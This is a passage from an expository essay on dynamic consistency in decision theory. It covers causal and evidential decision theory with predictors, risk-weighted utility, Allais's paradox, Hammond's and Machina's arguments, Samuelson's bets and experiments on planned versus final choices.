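Schwarz considers two responses to a problem with no stable solution. The first is that refusing both boxes is still better than buying one, so the buyer would refuse on Tuesday and have no reason to pay on Monday. The second is that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the buyer's options. In that case, if he expects to buy a box, he should pay the 20 cents. Schwarz isn't sure how bad that would be, since the buyer would be paying to avoid a purchase that CDT wouldn't have approved.

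Dynamic deliberation leads to a different result, although it also takes the buyer's inclinations into account. It ends when the options he is still considering look equally good to him. Here he can end up evenly divided between the boxes, with each worth 50 cents, and no longer considering refusal. If he then takes one, the seller makes her usual 25 cents. He avoids this loss on Schwarz's approach only because it also requires the state of indecision to be worth staying in. Neither approach prevents the costly swap in Gallow's cycle.

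### Tossing a coin

Tossing a coin might seem a simpler way for the buyer to avoid losing money. If the seller can't predict how the coin will land, the buyer can let it pick a box and make money on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer, writing before Schwarz's post, discuss this proposal as a defence of the general idea that a choice must be ratifiable.

They first point out that a follower of orthodox CDT needn't toss the coin. By his calculation, a random choice between two boxes can't be worth more than the better of them, so he is at most indifferent, and he may break ties predictably, for example alphabetically. Solomon finds the same indifference in a case by Ahmed, in which the man fleeing Death may toss a coin that Death can't predict. The coin would give him an even chance of survival, while anyone watching would expect him to die if he simply picked a city. Under dynamic deliberation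 he is still indifferent between tossing the coin and going to either city. Ahmed thinks he should obviously toss it.

A buyer who accepts only ratifiable options has to toss the coin, but the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that even if nobody can foresee how the coin will land, the decision to use it should be as predictable as any other. Against such a seller, the buyer again has no ratifiable option. If he supposes that he will toss the coin, he expects empty boxes and would prefer to buy nothing. If he supposes that he will buy nothing, he expects full boxes and would prefer to buy one.

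In this version, an orthodox buyer may keep his dollar, because if he believes the seller expected him to toss a coin, he will think both boxes are probably empty. So Oesterheld and Conitzer describe another version, in which the seller watches him and removes the money if she sees him choose at random. Tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty, which gives even a causal decision theorist a reason not to do it. He then faces the original offer again and buys a box.

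The buyer's defender could insist that a rational person can hide even the fact that he is choosing at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that one might as well say that nobody can set up such scenarios, or that they are irrelevant. This seems a fair reply to anyone who wants a theory for all agents, including predictable ones, but it doesn't refute Schwarz's claim about a buyer whose indecision the seller can't read. Both sides agree that such a buyer would make money, but they disagree about how much that matters for CDT.

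### A risk-averse causalist

In Two Rooms, Spencer's case of the envelope and the two boxes, the agent takes $35 because she knows that in the other room she would pass up the $40 envelope for a box that is probably empty. The argument assumes that she is indifferent to risk. Solomon drops that assumption and finds that CDT can then favour the envelope.

He uses a theory by Lara Buchak in which an agent gives less weight to the better outcomes of a gamble than their probabilities would suggest. Suppose she squares the probabilities. She values a gamble at its worst outcome, plus each further improvement multiplied by the squared probability of doing at least that well. The boxes hold nothing, $50 or $100. If P_E and P_B are her probabilities that the predictor expected her to take the envelope or box B, then box A is worth

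50 × (P_E + P_B)² + 50 × P_B²

to her. If she thinks it 50 per cent likely that he expected the envelope and 25 per cent likely that he expected each box, this comes to $31.25, and box B is worth the same. She therefore prefers the envelope. Since she now expects to get $40 in the room, she has no reason to take the $35.

Solomon acknowledges that this depends on her beliefs and on her attitude to risk. It also depends on when she has those beliefs. Suppose, as he does in one calculation, that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time and that his mistakes fall equally on the other two options. Once she has settled on the envelope, she thinks it 90 per cent likely that he expected this. Each box is then worth

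50 × 0.95² + 50 × 0.05² = $45.25

which is more than the envelope. So her choice doesn't look best once she has made it.

Solomon adds dynamic deliberation and finds that the causalist ends up indifferent between all three options, about 85 per cent confident that she will take the envelope and 7 per cent confident for each box. He reasonably takes this to show that she may well take the envelope. But it doesn't clearly solve her problem in Two Rooms. If those figures are the chances of what she will do in the room, she has about a 13 per cent chance of coming out with nothing. By her own way of weighing risks, entering is then worth only about $30, so she still takes the $35. To expect $40, she would have to be sure of taking the envelope, and that certainty would make the boxes look better.

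Risk aversion also has a mixed effect on the buyer. If he squares probabilities and thinks each box equally likely to be full, he values buying a box at 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents, so he keeps his money. But a more accurate seller could offer bigger prizes. If she is right 80 per cent of the time and offers prizes of $4.50, at least one box looks worth buying whatever he believes, and she makes 10 cents on average. On Monday he would want to avoid this purchase more than before. He values a 20 per cent chance of finding $4.50 at only 0.2² × $4.50, or 18 cents, so he would pay up to 82 cents to have her call off the sale.

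### Two extensions of EDT and one of CDT

The buyer's certain loss also depends on the value he assigns on Monday to Tuesday's purchase. CDT itself may not settle this. Everitt, Leike and Hutter studied the question in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) for artificial agents that alternate between acting and observing. In their model, a hidden state may influence both what the agent does and what it observes.

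They found two natural ways to extend EDT. An agent can treat only its next act as evidence about the hidden state, or its whole future policy. They illustrated the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. A man can pay a doctor to test him for the parasite and remove it, and afterwards he may or may not meet a kitten. Under both extensions he wouldn't pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence that he has the parasite. If he counts only his next act as evidence, he sees the doctor. If he counts his whole policy, his policy of not petting kittens is already evidence that he doesn't have the parasite, so he doesn't pay for the doctor, even if he never meets a kitten.

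CDT has only one natural extension to sequences of choices. A causal decision theorist doesn't treat the act she is choosing as evidence, so considering her future acts as well gives her no further evidence about what she will observe next. Everitt and colleagues prove that she makes the same prediction whether she judges the next act or the whole policy.

The buyer would choose differently under the extension by Everitt and colleagues. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's account, on Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase as he would any other event and expects to lose 25 cents. Under the extension, he would value the purchase on Monday by the same causal calculation he will use on Tuesday, and expect to gain at least 50 cents. He would therefore refuse to pay, and buy a box. He would lose 25 cents on average, but a loss would no longer be certain. However, on Monday he would be ignoring good evidence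 about a purchase he isn't yet making, and most causalists would say that only a present choice gives him a reason to ignore such evidence.

All three extensions require the agent to adopt a policy that it would still choose at every later point. This requirement rules out changes of mind by definition, so the extensions can't show whether followers of either theory would be dynamically consistent without it.

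Before CDT gives any advice, a modeller must also decide which uncertainty belongs to the hidden state and which is chance that operates after the agent acts. Everitt and colleagues show that one can replace any set of hidden states with a single state without changing the probabilities of acts and observations. This makes no difference to EDT, but CDT then agrees with the version of EDT that counts the next act as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, this would mean treating the million as appearing by chance after the choice, with odds that depend on the choice. That is clearly a mistake, because the contents of the box are settled before the agent chooses. In less artificial cases the right division may be unclear, and Everitt and colleagues describe the general question as open.

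### How to model causes

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) raise the related possibility that dynamic consistency depends on how we represent causation. In one approach, equations describe how some variables depend on others, and an act sets a variable to a chosen value. In the other, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, we ask what would happen in the possible world most like ours in which the agent performs the act.

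Setting one variable and then another has the same effect in the equations as setting both at once. So Halpern and Piermont expect an agent who reasons with the equations to be dynamically consistent about simple sequences of acts. If she prefers setting Y and Z to setting Y and W, she will still prefer setting Z to setting W once she has set Y. If she reasons with possible worlds instead, her first act takes her to a new world, and the worlds most like it may differ from those most like the world she started from. The order of her acts can then matter, and she may lose some of her consistency.

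They haven't proved this, because their theorems cover only single-step decisions and they leave sequences to future work. They also limit the claim to unconditional acts, whereas most plans in this dispute are conditional. The buyer's problem also has a different source, since he changes his mind about what his purchase is evidence of, not about what it would cause. Still, if their claim is right, two causal decision theorists with the same beliefs and desires could differ in dynamic consistency because they represent causes differently.

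### What a testable theory would specify

A theory that we could test on sequences would have to include more than a formula for the value of an act. It would need to specify:

- which beliefs the agent uses, and whether a choice must still look best once she has made it
- what she should do, and what she should expect of herself, when no option is stable or several are equally good
- whether she values a later act by the evidence it would provide or only by its effects
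- how far she trusts herself to choose rationally, including after a mistake
- whether an earlier plan can give her a reason to act
- which differences between outcomes she may care about, and how she may weigh risks
- how to represent what depends on her acts and what doesn't

The description of the case must also be complete. For example, it must include how well the predictor does against people who toss coins or can't make up their minds. The buyer's sale shows how much such details matter. In each row of this table, the buyer follows some version of CDT, wants only money and is indifferent to risk.

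| What we add to CDT | On Monday | On Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He uses his beliefs before deliberation, and on Monday treats the purchase like any other event | Pays | No sale | Loses $0.20 for certain |
| He uses the same beliefs, but on Monday values the purchase only by its effects | Refuses | Buys a box | Loses $0.25 on average |
| His choice must look best once made, and the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end | Refuses | Ends up with one of the boxes | Gains $0.50 on average |
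| His choice must look best once made, the seller can foresee this, and refusing both boxes counts as best when nothing is stable | Refuses | Refuses | $0 |
| As in the previous row, but no option counts as best, and he expects to buy | Pays | No sale | Loses $0.20 for certain |

A defender of CDT can avoid the certain loss by adopting an assumption from one of the three middle rows, but he then has to accept its consequences in other cases. If he requires stable choices, for instance, he still has to explain the $60 swap in Gallow's cycle. If he changes his assumptions whenever a new case causes trouble for his theory, no sequence of choices could count for or against it.

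Evidential decision theorists have less to specify in the buyer's case, where both extensions of EDT lead him to keep his money. But they still have to say whether the man with the kitten should see the doctor.

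## The same dispute about risk and ambiguity

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about cases with predictors, but they agree that a rational person maximizes expected utility. Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether sequences of choices show that this is true. The cases in this older debate contain no predictors, so a person's choice is never evidence about something she can't influence, and CDT and EDT recommend the same choices. Any trouble must come from how she weighs risks or how she connects one choice with the next.

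### Allais's lottery

The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. An agent chooses between L1 and L2, and then, in a separate problem, between L3 and L4. What she wins depends on which of 100 tickets comes up. These are the amounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
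| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 can't leave them with nothing. But they prefer L3 to L4, because both will probably pay nothing and L3 has the bigger prize.

L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. If we cover up that column, the two choices are identical. According to the sure-thing principle, a preference between two options should not depend on outcomes they have in common, so anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should also prefer L4 to L3. Expected utility theory implies this principle. For someone who maximizes expected utility, preferring L2 to L1 means that

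0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0)

and preferring L3 to L4 means the opposite. No set of utilities can make both true.

Either many people are making a mistake, or the theory is too strict. Repeating the sure-thing principle is unlikely to persuade someone with Allais's preferences, since she already rejects it. Peter Hammond tried to derive the principle from premises she would find harder to give up.

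### Hammond's derivation

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, considers how an agent would behave in every finite decision tree, including trees with chance events and trees in which she learns something about the state of the world. His two main demands are that she act in the remaining part of a tree as she would if that part were the whole tree, and that the results she ends up with depend only on which results the tree makes available, not on the order or number of her choices.

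Suppose she would choose A over B if those were her only options. In a larger tree, chance gives her that choice with probability p and otherwise gives her C. If she gets the choice, the rest of the tree is the original problem, so she takes A.

In another tree, she chooses at the start between a lottery that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise, and one that gives her B with probability p and C otherwise. This tree offers the same results as the last one, so she has to choose the lottery that contains A. Therefore, if she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a lottery that mixes A with some third outcome to one that mixes B with that outcome in the same proportions. Economists call this the independence axiom. It is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for known probabilities, and the same reasoning about uncertain states of the world yields a version of the sure-thing principle.

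Hammond's demands also rule out cyclic preferences, such as those of the professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she picks A when all three are on offer. In a tree where she can take B or go on to a choice between A and C, all three are still available, so she should end up with A again. But if she went on, she would take C. A similar tree produces the same conflict if she picks B or C. If we also require that small changes in probability never change choices abruptly, anyone who meets all these demands must maximize expected utility.

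Hammond regards *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) as an advance on the earlier paper. In it, he proves that preferences pass his test if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both the independence axiom and a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

A theory can fail such a test without its followers losing money. The Cornell dissertation *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2000) argues that some violations of the standard axioms can't be exploited, even under the usual assumptions about later choices. McClennen had conjectured that all of them could be. If the dissertation is right, Hammond's results apply to more theories than money pumps do, but for some of those theories they show only that followers choose differently in trees that offer the same outcomes.

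### Machina's objection

Hammond's first demand is separability, which McClennen's resolute choosers violate. In 1989 Mark Machina objected that people who reject the sure-thing principle have no reason to accept separability. They think that what might have happened affects how good a gamble is, so if they had to forget the other branches at each choice point, they would be ignoring something they care about.

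Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she treated the rest of the decision tree as a new problem, she would have to agree, both now and after every later toss. She can sensibly refuse because Benjamin has already had his chance.

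One can defend Hammond by describing the outcomes more fully. If Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss, that is a different outcome from getting it because her mother picked her. If the mother cares about this difference, she can hand over the treat without violating separability. Philosophers have defended Allais's preferences in the same way, by saying that winning nothing is worse for someone who gave up a certain $2,400. L1 and L3 then no longer have the same outcome on ticket 1, so the preferences no longer conflict with the sure-thing principle.

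The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns, much as Gustafsson did about money pumps, that this strategy could excuse any violation of expected utility theory. The strategy seems right for the mother, because fairness is a good reason to care how Abigail got the treat. It helps less with an agent who wants only money and so values $0 the same whatever else she might have won. If she has Allais's preferences, she really rejects the sure-thing principle, and Machina's objection is the better defence.

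### Three principles that force a fourth

We can see what the two sides disagree about by turning Allais's lotteries into trees. Someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. If the number is between 35 and 100, the agent receives a fixed prize. If it is between 1 and 34, she learns this and chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 unless the ticket is number 1. The fixed prize is $2,400 in one tree and $0 in the other.

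Suppose an agent has Allais's preferences and accepts McClennen's three conditions on rational plans: dynamic consistency, separability, and plan reduction. Under plan reduction, it makes no difference whether she carries out a plan in one choice or several.

In the tree with the $2,400 prize, her possible plans amount to L1 and L2, so by plan reduction the best plan is to take the certain $2,400. In the other tree they amount to L3 and L4, so the best plan is to gamble. Dynamic consistency requires her to follow these plans, so she takes the $2,400 in the first tree and gambles in the second. But once she reaches her choice, the rest of the tree is the same in both cases, so separability requires her to make the same choice in both. Anyone who accepts all three principles must therefore satisfy the sure-thing principle.

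This argument doesn't show which principle she should give up. Hammond keeps all three and rejects Allais's preferences. Machina and McClennen keep the preferences and drop separability, so their agent takes the certain money in one tree and gambles in the other, as she planned.

Other economists drop dynamic consistency instead. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues name Karni and Safra, Gilboa and Schmeidler, and Siniscalchi as examples. An agent who drops dynamic consistency makes the same choice in both trees and so abandons her best plan in one of them. If she is sophisticated, meaning that she foresees this, she may also reject plan reduction. She can argue that a plan she wouldn't carry out was never available to her, so it doesn't matter how good it would be as a single option.

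People who agree that trees are fair tests of theories can still disagree about which theories fail them. Teddy Seidenfeld, for example, accepts such tests but rejects Hammond's idea of consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he proposes a subtler test, which concerns later choice points where the agent is indifferent between her best options. Theories that give up only independence fail this test, while those that give up a complete and transitive ranking pass. McClennen, Hammond and Rabinowicz have criticised his argument.

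### Paying not to know

Briggs raised a more practical objection to Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which rejects the sure-thing principle. People who follow the theory can end up with a plan that gives them less in every possible state of the world than another available plan. An example with two coins shows how this can happen.

If the first coin lands tails, the agent wins $100. If it lands heads, she can choose either $30 or a second toss, which pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. She can look at the first coin for free before choosing, or pay $5 to commit to a choice now, without looking.

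Suppose she squares probabilities, as in the risk-averse causalist's calculation for the envelope and the boxes, and let dollars stand in for utility. Before the first toss, a plan to take the second toss gives her three chances in four of $100, so she values it at

0.75² × $100 = $56.25.

A plan to take the $30 guarantees her that much, with an even chance of $70 more, so she values it at

$30 + 0.5² × $70 = $47.50.

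She therefore prefers to plan on the second toss. But once the first coin has landed heads, she values the second toss at only 0.5² × $100, or $25, and prefers the $30. Both plans pay $100 if the first coin lands tails, yet that $100 affects which plan she prefers. If tails paid nothing, she would plan to take the $30, because she would value that plan at $7.50 and the other at $6.25.

If she is sophisticated, she knows that after looking at the coin she would take the $30, so looking is worth $47.50 to her. Paying $5 to commit herself to the second toss is worth $51.25 to her, so she pays to avoid free information.

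| | First coin tails | Heads, then heads | Heads, then tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $5 and commits to the second toss | $95 | $95 | −$5 |
| Looks for free and takes the second toss | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Looks for free and takes the $30 | $100 | $30 | $30 |

However the coins land, she has $5 less than she would have had by looking and then taking the second toss. Like the buyer who paid 20 cents on Monday, she has spent money to stop herself from making a choice. She wouldn't mind seeing the first coin after committing herself, so she doesn't object to the information itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that one can read such losses as an aversion either to information or to having more options later.

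A naive agent could do even worse. Suppose she starts with a ticket that pays $100 on tails and $30 on heads. She pays $5 to replace the $30 with the second toss. If the first coin lands heads, she pays another $2 to get the $30 back. She ends up $5 poorer on tails and $7 poorer on heads than if she had kept her ticket.

One defence of Buchak's agent appeals to sophisticated choice. The middle row of the table describes something she wouldn't do, because she would take the $30 as soon as she saw heads. Her real alternatives are the top and bottom rows, and neither is better in every case. Buchak has also defended paying to avoid evidence by distinguishing epistemic from instrumental rationality. Free evidence may make the agent's beliefs more accurate, but it doesn't follow that it will help her get more of what she wants. People who think beliefs should serve practical ends would contest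 this distinction, according to the encyclopedia entry.

A critic can answer that the middle row is out of reach only because of the agent's attitude to risk, which is what is in question. A person who maximized expected utility would never pay the $5 when faced with the same coins. The sophisticated defence shows that paying is sensible given what the agent will do later, as almost everyone agreed about the buyer on Monday, but it doesn't justify that later choice.

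Buchak is also sympathetic to the other defence, resolute choice. A resolute agent looks at the coin for free and, if it lands heads, takes the second toss as she planned. She avoids the loss, but she has to turn down $30 and take a gamble that she would value at $25 on its own. Machina would add that she shouldn't value it on its own, since the chance of $100 on tails was part of the risk she accepted.

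Briggs also argues that people who give up the sure-thing principle lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. Someone who accepts it can ignore tickets 35 to 100 when she compares two of Allais's lotteries. A follower of Buchak has to consider those tickets, and perhaps other risks that have nothing to do with the lottery. In her reply, Buchak maintains that her theory's followers are rational, though she grants that such objections reveal some of its disadvantages. This seems fair. The $5 is a real disadvantage of combining her theory with sophisticated choice, and the second toss is a real disadvantage of combining it with resolute choice, but neither shows that a person has to care about risk as expected utility theory requires.

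### A hundred good bets

Risk-averse people can also lose out without anyone charging them a fee. The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. The hundred bets would bring him $5,000 on average, with about a 0.04 per cent chance of losing money overall.

Samuelson proved that these preferences conflict with expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth the other bets could leave him with. Suppose he has taken 99 of the bets. Whatever he has won or lost, he would rather not take the last one, so by the sure-thing principle he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to no bets at all.

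H. Orri Stefánsson thinks the colleague's preferences are rationally permissible, and asks what the colleague should do if the bets come one at a time. Stefánsson argues that he will refuse them all, even if he remembers how many are still to come. He will refuse the last bet because there are no others left to combine it with. At the one before, he foresees this refusal, so he again faces what is in effect a single bet and refuses it. The same reasoning leads him to refuse every earlier bet, including the first, which he would have accepted if he had expected to accept enough of the others.

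A version with three bets shows the effect in figures. Suppose the colleague squares probabilities. He values one bet at

−$100 + 0.5² × $300 = −$25

and refuses it. Two bets together are still worth −$12.50 to him. But three together can't do worse than a loss of $300, and he has a 7 in 8 chance of at least breaking even, an even chance of winning at least $300, and a 1 in 8 chance of winning $600. He values them at

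−$300 + $300 × (0.875² + 0.5² + 0.125²) = $9.38

and would accept. If they come one by one, he refuses each of them and gets nothing. He would pay $5 to be made to take all three, although he could have taken the same three for free.

Stefánsson compares the colleague at different times to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Hedden does with the Russian nobleman. At each time, the colleague hopes his later selves will accept their bets, but he can't choose for them. The comparison is exact only for the late bets. The first self would gladly accept his bet if he could count on the later selves to accept theirs, whereas a prisoner would defect even if he could count on the other to cooperate.

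Stefánsson rejects the resolute solution because he thinks it can never be rational to choose against what one truly prefers at the time. He adds that anyone who disagrees will find it hard to explain why people in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma shouldn't be resolute as well. In both cases, no player can choose for the others or rely on an outside force to make them cooperate. A few philosophers, including McClennen and Gauthier, accept that the prisoners should be resolute too. Others could reply that the colleague, unlike the prisoners, can make a single decision at the outset to take all the bets. But Stefánsson thinks that such a decision leaves the later choices open, so the question is again whether making a plan gives a person a reason to keep to it.

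In his view, the colleague is unlucky but not irrational. He would have done better with other preferences, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to change the ones he has, at least if such situations are rare enough. That condition is the weakest part of the defence. Stefánsson himself says that life offers us many independent risks that are favourable on average, which is why the puzzle matters in practice. If so, such situations may be common, and someone who refuses every such risk may miss out on a lot over a lifetime. Whether this is a reason to become less cautious depends on how much he minds the risks.

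### What people do in experiments

Psychologists and economists have tested which of the principles people follow. In *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000) report five experiments with 208 students at Purdue and Indiana universities. They knew of only one earlier experiment on these principles, by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, in which each participant made a single choice.

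Each student worked through a tree on a computer. To reach the last choice, she had to get through four chance events, each with an 84 per cent probability of success, so she had about an even chance of getting there. In the first four experiments, the last choice was between 50 cents for certain and a gamble with equal chances of $1.20 and a set of 10 to 50 arithmetic problems. In the fifth, it was between a sum from $7 to $11 and a gamble that might pay more or less.

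The students faced this last choice in three situations. Sometimes they planned it at the start of the tree, sometimes they made it after reaching the end, and sometimes on its own with no tree before it. A dynamically consistent agent should choose the same option in the first two situations. If she accepts separability, she should choose the same option in the last two.

| Share of choices in favour of the gamble | Planned at the start | Made at the end | Made on its own |
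|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue, two experiments | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Indiana, two experiments | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Indiana, larger sums | 61% | 50% | 44% |

The planned choices differed significantly from the other two kinds in every row, and the other two never differed significantly from each other. Students at Indiana tended to plan on taking the gamble, then prefer the certain reward when it was time to choose. Busemeyer and colleagues explain this with a theory that people pay more attention to consequences as they get closer, and that attention to bad consequences usually increases more.

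Students also gave different answers about 30 per cent of the time when the same question came up twice with other problems in between. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore counted only reversals beyond this rate. Plans and final choices disagreed 8 percentage points more often than repeated answers to the same question. Final choices and choices made in isolation disagreed only 1 point more often, which could easily be chance. So these students mostly respected separability, but they violated dynamic consistency more often than their ordinary inconsistency would explain.

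This evidence against resolute choice is weaker than it looks. In most of these comparisons, the plan and the final choice belonged to different rounds. In rounds where a student made a plan, the computer carried it out, and in rounds where she chose at the end, she had usually made no plan. A perfectly resolute person could therefore answer differently in the two rounds without breaking a resolution. In two of the experiments, students made a plan and later chose again in the same round, and there the excess was only about 5 points. They may simply have remembered their plans, as Busemeyer and colleagues suggest, but remembering a plan is part of being resolute.

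Bleichrodt and colleagues studied ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. They tested 157 participants in Rotterdam on a version of Daniel Ellsberg's problem. A bag contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Participants won €10 if the colour they bet on came up. Many people in such experiments bet on red because they know its chances, even though blue and yellow are each slightly more likely on average. The experimenters classed 51 participants as averse to ambiguity and 66 as neutral. Most of the rest gave mixed answers.

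A second bag held 200 cards, half of them odd-numbered and half even-numbered, with the same mix of colours in each half. Participants chose one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even, or the reverse, guaranteed 67 winning cards, whatever the mix. Betting on red both times gave 66. Participants then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose a colour again.

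Someone who made the combined bet, with blue for odd cards, and then learns that the card is odd now has an ordinary ambiguous bet on blue. If she dislikes ambiguity and treats the rest of the problem as new, she switches to red. If she keeps to her plan, she stays with blue, which she wouldn't choose if she faced the problem afresh. The experimenters call separability "consequentialism", and they tested it by comparing the participant's choice after the new information with her bet on the first bag.

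Of the participants averse to ambiguity, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated separability. Of the neutral participants, 21 per cent violated each. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who had chosen one of the combined bets, only four kept to it and 17 switched to red. The results resemble those of an earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, in which people only imagined receiving the information.

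Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that economists who want to describe people averse to ambiguity should give up dynamic consistency and keep separability. As a description this is well supported, with two reservations. The participants didn't know that they would get to choose again, so they had no reason to make a resolution or to predict what they would do later. Also, 43 of the 157 participants bet on red both times, although another bet was certain to give them a better chance. The difference came to only 5 cents on average, so some of them may not have thought it worth working out.

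Neither study can show which principle a rational person would keep. Machina and McClennen don't claim that most people stick to their plans, nor does Hammond claim that most people maximize expected utility. If a majority could settle the matter, people's choices in Allais's lottery would have refuted the sure-thing principle long ago. Nor did the students who answered one question in two ways show that doing so is reasonable. At most, the experiments show which advice would be hard to follow. If people rarely carry out plans of this kind, a risk-averse person may do better to find a way of binding herself than to rely on being resolute.

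### Advice for steady people

For Johanna Thoma, whether a student who gives two answers to one question has done anything wrong depends on what the student wants. She argues in *Advice for the Steady* (2017) that the main requirements of standard decision theory hold only for people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. These requirements include the sure-thing principle, having a complete and transitive ranking, and choosing what one ranks highest.

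She thinks the usual arguments from sequences of choices conflate two standards of success. By one standard, a person succeeds if she satisfies her preferences between the options in front of her. The agent with the two coins does this, since she prefers paying $5 to looking at the first coin, and she pays. To complain that she has wasted the $5, we have to appeal to something more basic, such as her desire for money.

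According to Thoma, basic desires are the better standard, and they can explain what is wrong with throwing money away. But they don't clearly require an agent always to follow her preferences between gambles, because more than one ranking of gambles may reasonably summarize her basic desires. Suppose she looks at the first coin for free and it lands heads. She would normally take the $30, but she could take the second toss this time without losing money to anyone. She can therefore avoid the loss without adopting preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle. She has a reason against making such exceptions only if she wants to choose the same way whenever she faces the same options.

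Thoma and Stefánsson both think that a person can rationally violate the sure-thing principle, but Stefánsson thinks that a person's preferences at the moment of choice determine what they should do. On this view, Samuelson's colleague must refuse the last bet because he prefers to refuse it. Thoma doesn't treat that preference as the final standard, so on her approach he may be able to take the bet without being irrational.

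Thoma's conclusion is less permissive in practice than it sounds, because many people want to be steady. People can plan and cooperate more easily if they can predict their own choices. But this desire varies in strength, and other desires may outweigh it. If a cautious investor cares a little about being steady and a great deal about avoiding losses, Thoma's argument gives the investor some reason to satisfy the sure-thing principle but may not require it. The agents in the standard tests care only about money, so they have no desire to be steady, and on Thoma's view nothing in their situation requires them to obey the axioms that the tests are supposed to support.
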